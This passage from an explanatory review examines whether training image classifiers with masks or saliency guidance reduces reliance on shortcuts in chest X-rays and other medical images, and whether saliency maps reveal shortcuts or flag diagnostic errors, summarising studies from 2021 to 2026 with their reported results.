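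ActDiff also scored higher with the misleading correlation (0.68) than with none (0.60). A network that had learned to ignore the view should score about the same in both cases. One way to score higher is to give higher pneumonia scores to images from whichever view has more pneumonia in the test set. A slowly trained network could do this by chance for an epoch or two, and a selection rule that uses validation images with the reversed correlation would then keep that epoch. The Masked networks also fit this explanation. They scored at chance without a correlation, so they could barely detect pneumonia in intact images, yet they averaged 0.56 on the reversed test, with a very large spread between seeds. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Measuring AUC separately within each view would test it, because a preference between views can't raise the AUC within one view.

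The paper doesn't explain why the baseline's test AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.37. The baseline has no λ, so the only known changes are the validation data and the number of seeds. Choosing epochs on validation data where the shortcut works should have lowered the test AUC, if anything, and the difference is far too large to be due to the seeds.

The results on the site task held up much better in the same check. Masked scored 0.78 ± 0.03, GradMask 0.74 ± 0.03 and ActDiff 0.69 ± 0.03, compared with 0.64 ± 0.07 for the baseline. The gains of Masked and GradMask were larger than in the main experiment and easier to distinguish from the variation between seeds, even though the validation images did not reflect the shift. The remaining settings still came from the original search on reversed data, but these figures are the paper's best support for the claim that training with masks can help.

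## What have later studies found?

No exact replication of the 2021 experiments seems to have appeared by November 2026. Later studies have instead separately tested the two beliefs behind them: that training with masks helps under a distribution shift, and that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut or a likely error. Results for training with masks are mixed and depend a lot on what the masks cover and how the network uses them. The evidence on saliency maps is mostly discouraging.

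### Training with location information

Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, came closest to repeating the 2021 study. They tested ActDiff and RRR on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They trained and validated the networks on 1,170 X-rays from one collection, then tested them on four other sets of 4,607 X-rays each, which differed in the hospital, the patients' age or both. This shift was more natural than the one in the 2021 study because nobody planted a shortcut or reversed a correlation. Before testing, they had only images from the original collection, so they could not have chosen settings on shifted data.

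The first masks outlined the collapsed area. With these, ActDiff did worse than ordinary training on all four sets. RRR also did slightly worse, but within the margin of error. The researchers suspected that the outlines left out useful parts of the image. An expert's recorded eye movements covered most of the lung area, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer parts of both lungs matter most for this diagnosis. Masks of the outer lungs raised ActDiff's average AUC on the four sets from 0.696 to 0.759, almost level with ordinary training. Enlarging the original outlines raised it only to 0.717, so the choice of region mattered as well as its size.

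ActDiff and RRR only beat ordinary training once the researchers also enlarged the training and validation data to 8,540 images. These are the average AUCs on the four shifted sets:

| Data and masks | Ordinary training | ActDiff | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, outlines | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.751 |
| Larger set, outlines | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Larger set, outer lungs | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.787 |

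Parmar and colleagues conclude that networks need both better masks and more data. But adding data alone removed ActDiff's deficit, so narrow masks seem to be harmful mainly when data are scarce. The final gains are small and are based on three random seeds.

This fits the 2021 results fairly well, since the gains that held up best there came with the wide circular mask rather than the small pneumonia boxes. However, Parmar and colleagues didn't compare saliency maps, so their study doesn't show that better maps caused their gains.

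Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, got a much better result on the same disease, using X-rays from the same source. (The two papers share three authors.) The shortcut they studied was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on tubes will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The researchers therefore calculated a "robust" AUC using only patients with either a tube or a collapsed lung, but not both. A network that detected only tubes would score 0.

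They also tried melanoma, a skin cancer, with test images that reversed the correlations with seven shortcuts, such as rulers and ink marks.

| Training labels | Collapsed lung, all patients | Collapsed lung, robust | Melanoma, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present or absent | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Exact outlines | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Saab and colleagues trained the network to predict where the disease is, rather than penalizing saliency. When an X-ray has only one label, a positive label applies to the whole image, including any chest tube. Outlining the disease gives each pixel its own label, and the tube's pixels are mostly negative, which gives the network direct evidence that a tube is not a collapsed lung.

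Their mathematical argument assumes that the shortcut and the disease never overlap. Among pixels labeled positive, it measures how much knowing that a pixel belongs to the shortcut helps predict whether it belongs to the disease. This quantity must fall to zero as the labels approach the exact outline of the disease, because every positive pixel then belongs to the disease. The argument makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't prove that a network will ignore the shortcut.

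The assumption failed in the melanoma experiments. The boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the outlines and included more of the shortcuts, which is probably why the boxes didn't help. Even the network trained on outlines was most sensitive to shortcuts that often lie on top of the skin lesion, such as hair, and least sensitive to dark image corners. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach struggles with shifts spread evenly across the image.

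Narrow masks were better in one study and wide masks in the other, but the results are compatible. If a strong shortcut lies close to the disease, a wide mask includes it. Without such a shortcut, a narrow mask mostly removes useful context. Choosing the right width therefore requires knowing which shortcuts the data contain.

The robust AUC rose by 0.36 while the AUC for all patients rose by only 0.02, so the networks probably relied less on tubes rather than just improving in general. This result supports training with location information. But the researchers reported no saliency maps for these networks, so it is unclear whether better maps caused the gain or whether a saliency map would have shown it.

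### Training the map itself

Two studies from 2025 trained networks to produce particular saliency maps. One of them, *From Attribution to Action* by Hong, Chen and colleagues, uses no human-drawn masks. Its method, ALIGN, trains a second network to select a region from which the classifier can recognize the object, while leaving as little useful evidence as possible outside it. The classifier learns to match its map to that region. The maps come from Grad-CAM, a coarse saliency method that weights the activations in a deep layer by their effect on the score. The second network could still select a shortcut, since a shortcut also lets the classifier predict the label.

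The researchers trained models on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. On VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairings of training and test collections, but did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. When trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, it scored 96.6%, against 90.0% for ordinary training. With SUN09 as the training collection instead, it scored 65.8%, against 73.4% for ordinary training.

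On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairings and beat ordinary training in 6. It did better by AUC, ranking first in 6. The abstract's claim that ALIGN "consistently outperforms" its rivals is too strong for these results.

A comparison with deliberately poor masks would give the best evidence on whether the maps caused the gains. Hong and colleagues made such a comparison, using each image's own brightness as the mask, but they tested only on images from the training collection. On one of the VLCS collections, accuracy was 86.90% with the brightness masks, 86.91% with ALIGN and 85.61% without any guidance. The brightness masks did worse than ALIGN on the other three collections, so the content of the mask may matter, but some of the benefit could come from using any mask at all. Viviano and colleagues had raised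 a similar possibility in 2019.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, started from networks that already learned to match human maps of the important regions. They then added constraints on the map for the wrong class, for example that it should highlight the regions people had not marked. Their results are averages over ten networks per method:

| Task | Human guidance only | Best added constraint |
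|---|---|---|
| Fake faces from other generators | 0.602 | 0.651 |
| Unfamiliar attacks on iris scanners | 0.786 | 0.790 |
| Chest X-rays, no intended shift | 0.866 | 0.857 |

The benefit of extra guidance thus depended on the task. All the networks had human guidance, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the annotations themselves helped. The gain on faces was also narrower than the average suggests. The two constraints that reached 0.651 improved detection of fakes from the four StyleGAN generators, one of which had supplied fakes for training, but not fakes from ProGAN or StarGAN.

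A side experiment by Piland and colleagues casts more doubt on the idea that a good saliency map shows a network is using good evidence. They trained networks to highlight the edges of the image in the map for the correct class, which earlier work had shown needn't reduce accuracy. For a chest X-ray, the map highlighted the edges, but subtracting the map for the wrong class made the chest visible again. If training can produce a bad map for a network that uses sensible evidence, it can presumably also produce a good map for one that relies on a shortcut. A penalty on saliency may therefore improve the map more than it improves the network.

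### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Viviano and colleagues couldn't be sure which features their X-ray networks used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag or stripes to images of one class, or blurred the background. They then added the shortcut to other images to measure directly whether a network relied on it. They counted a network as reliant if this switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10%.

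They compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On hand X-rays, the maps of networks that relied on the tag did pick it out, scoring between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map with only the tag highlighted. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

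A user who doesn't suspect the tag might only inspect images without one. On such images, the maps of networks that rely on the tag and those of normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four saliency methods, and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal unknown shortcuts. But by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the maps did differ for three methods, although a user couldn't tell from the difference what is wrong.

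They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with saliency maps, even when participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people less confident without leading them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only with a different kind of tool, which tests for a concept that the user names, and only among people who had received the warning.

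Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticize the similarity scores. They made artificial maps that revealed a shortcut perfectly and others that were pure noise. On images without the shortcut, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the score barely distinguished them.

As an alternative, they trained a detector to tell from the maps whether a network relied on a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts in simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the detector on maps from 140 of these networks and tested it on maps from the other 60. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square and 83% when it was a stripe, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps evidently contain information that people tend to miss. But the detector was trained on examples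 of the same shortcut it was tested on, and a hospital looking for an unknown shortcut would have no such examples.

### Shortcuts without a location

One explanation for the 2021 results was that some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from breast MRI. The researchers trained networks to detect tumors on data in which all images with tumors came from scanners with one magnetic field strength and all images without tumors came from scanners with another. Field strength affects the whole image, and the researchers couldn't tell images from the two kinds of scanner apart by eye.

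The networks reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the planted correlation, but only 52% to 55% on test images without it. Networks trained on data without the correlation scored 77% to 82% on the test images. In ten repetitions with different patients, test accuracy stayed at around 50%. A network can therefore rely almost entirely on a shortcut that nobody can see or locate, at least when the correlation in the training data is perfect.

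Won and colleagues contrast field strength with what they call a local shortcut, whether the image is upside down. This shortcut misled networks just as badly, with a test accuracy of 52%. But turning an image upside down moves everything in it, so the shortcut isn't local in the way that a metal token in a corner is, and no mask could cover it. The study supports the explanation's premise that such shortcuts exist and are powerful, but it doesn't test whether saliency maps fail on them, because it includes no saliency maps or training with masks.

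The third shortcut in the study by Cardozo and colleagues, faint noise over every pixel, is a more direct test. The detector still recognized reliance on the noise from the saliency maps 72% of the time, which is worse than for the square and the stripe but well above guessing. A shortcut without a location can apparently leave traces in a saliency map, but checking whether the map falls inside a mask would be a poor way to find them.

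### Errors at a new hospital

The largest test of saliency maps among these studies examined individual diagnoses. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH X-rays. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each network classified every X-ray for the presence of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, making 303,768 predictions.

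For every decision, the researchers measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's saliency inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the saliency, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. A separate program outlined the chest, so a hospital could calculate E for a new patient without a doctor's annotation.

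Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site. If maps help catch these errors, E should be higher for correct positives than for wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for separating the two groups. Confidence here is the distance between the network's score and its threshold for a positive decision.

| Score | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
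|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, E | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, E | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

Only the convolutional network's maps in Hanoi were clearly informative, and even there confidence was more informative. The researchers then fitted an error detector on half of the NIH test patients, using confidence and how closely the network's outputs for an image and its mirrored copy agreed. Adding E never helped noticeably, and the results rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

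In Hanoi, adding E made the convolutional network's error detector worse by 0.023. At NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector gave E a negative weight. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases, since E was close to chance within single findings at both places (medians of 0.51 and 0.53). The NIH labels are also noisy because a program extracted them from written reports, whereas in Hanoi five radiologists agreed on each label.

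Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi gave E a positive weight but still no clear gain for positive decisions. The one exception to the negative results came with local labels, when E helped find diseases that the networks had missed, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site.

For the convolutional network, there is a simple reason why the map adds so little. Its last step averages evidence over all positions in a grid and adds a constant. If M(u,v) is the evidence for a disease at position (u,v), b is the constant and N is the number of positions, the score is

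z = b + (1/N) Σ M(u,v)

Grad-CAM displays the positive part of M, so the map is largely the score spread over the image. The map can still show where the evidence is, but when the network gives a healthy patient a high pneumonia score, the supposed evidence is usually in the chest, as it is in a sick patient. The transformer has no such averaging step, and two other saliency methods gave similarly poor results for it.

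This is a different question from the one in the 2021 study. Chapagai and colleagues judged single predictions rather than whole networks, and they did not train with masks or plant shortcuts in the data. A map might fail to separate correct from wrong diagnoses and still show that a network depends on hospital tags. Their measure is also coarse, since it treats the whole chest the same. A network could base its diagnosis on the wrong lung and still get a high E.

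Their data do allow a rough comparison of whole networks across hospitals. The transformer's maps were more concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH (the median E rose by 0.20), but its average AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.844 to 0.803. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated for four of ten findings and more concentrated for none, but its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The cleaner labels in Hanoi may explain some of that rise, and two networks at two outside sites are too few to establish a pattern.
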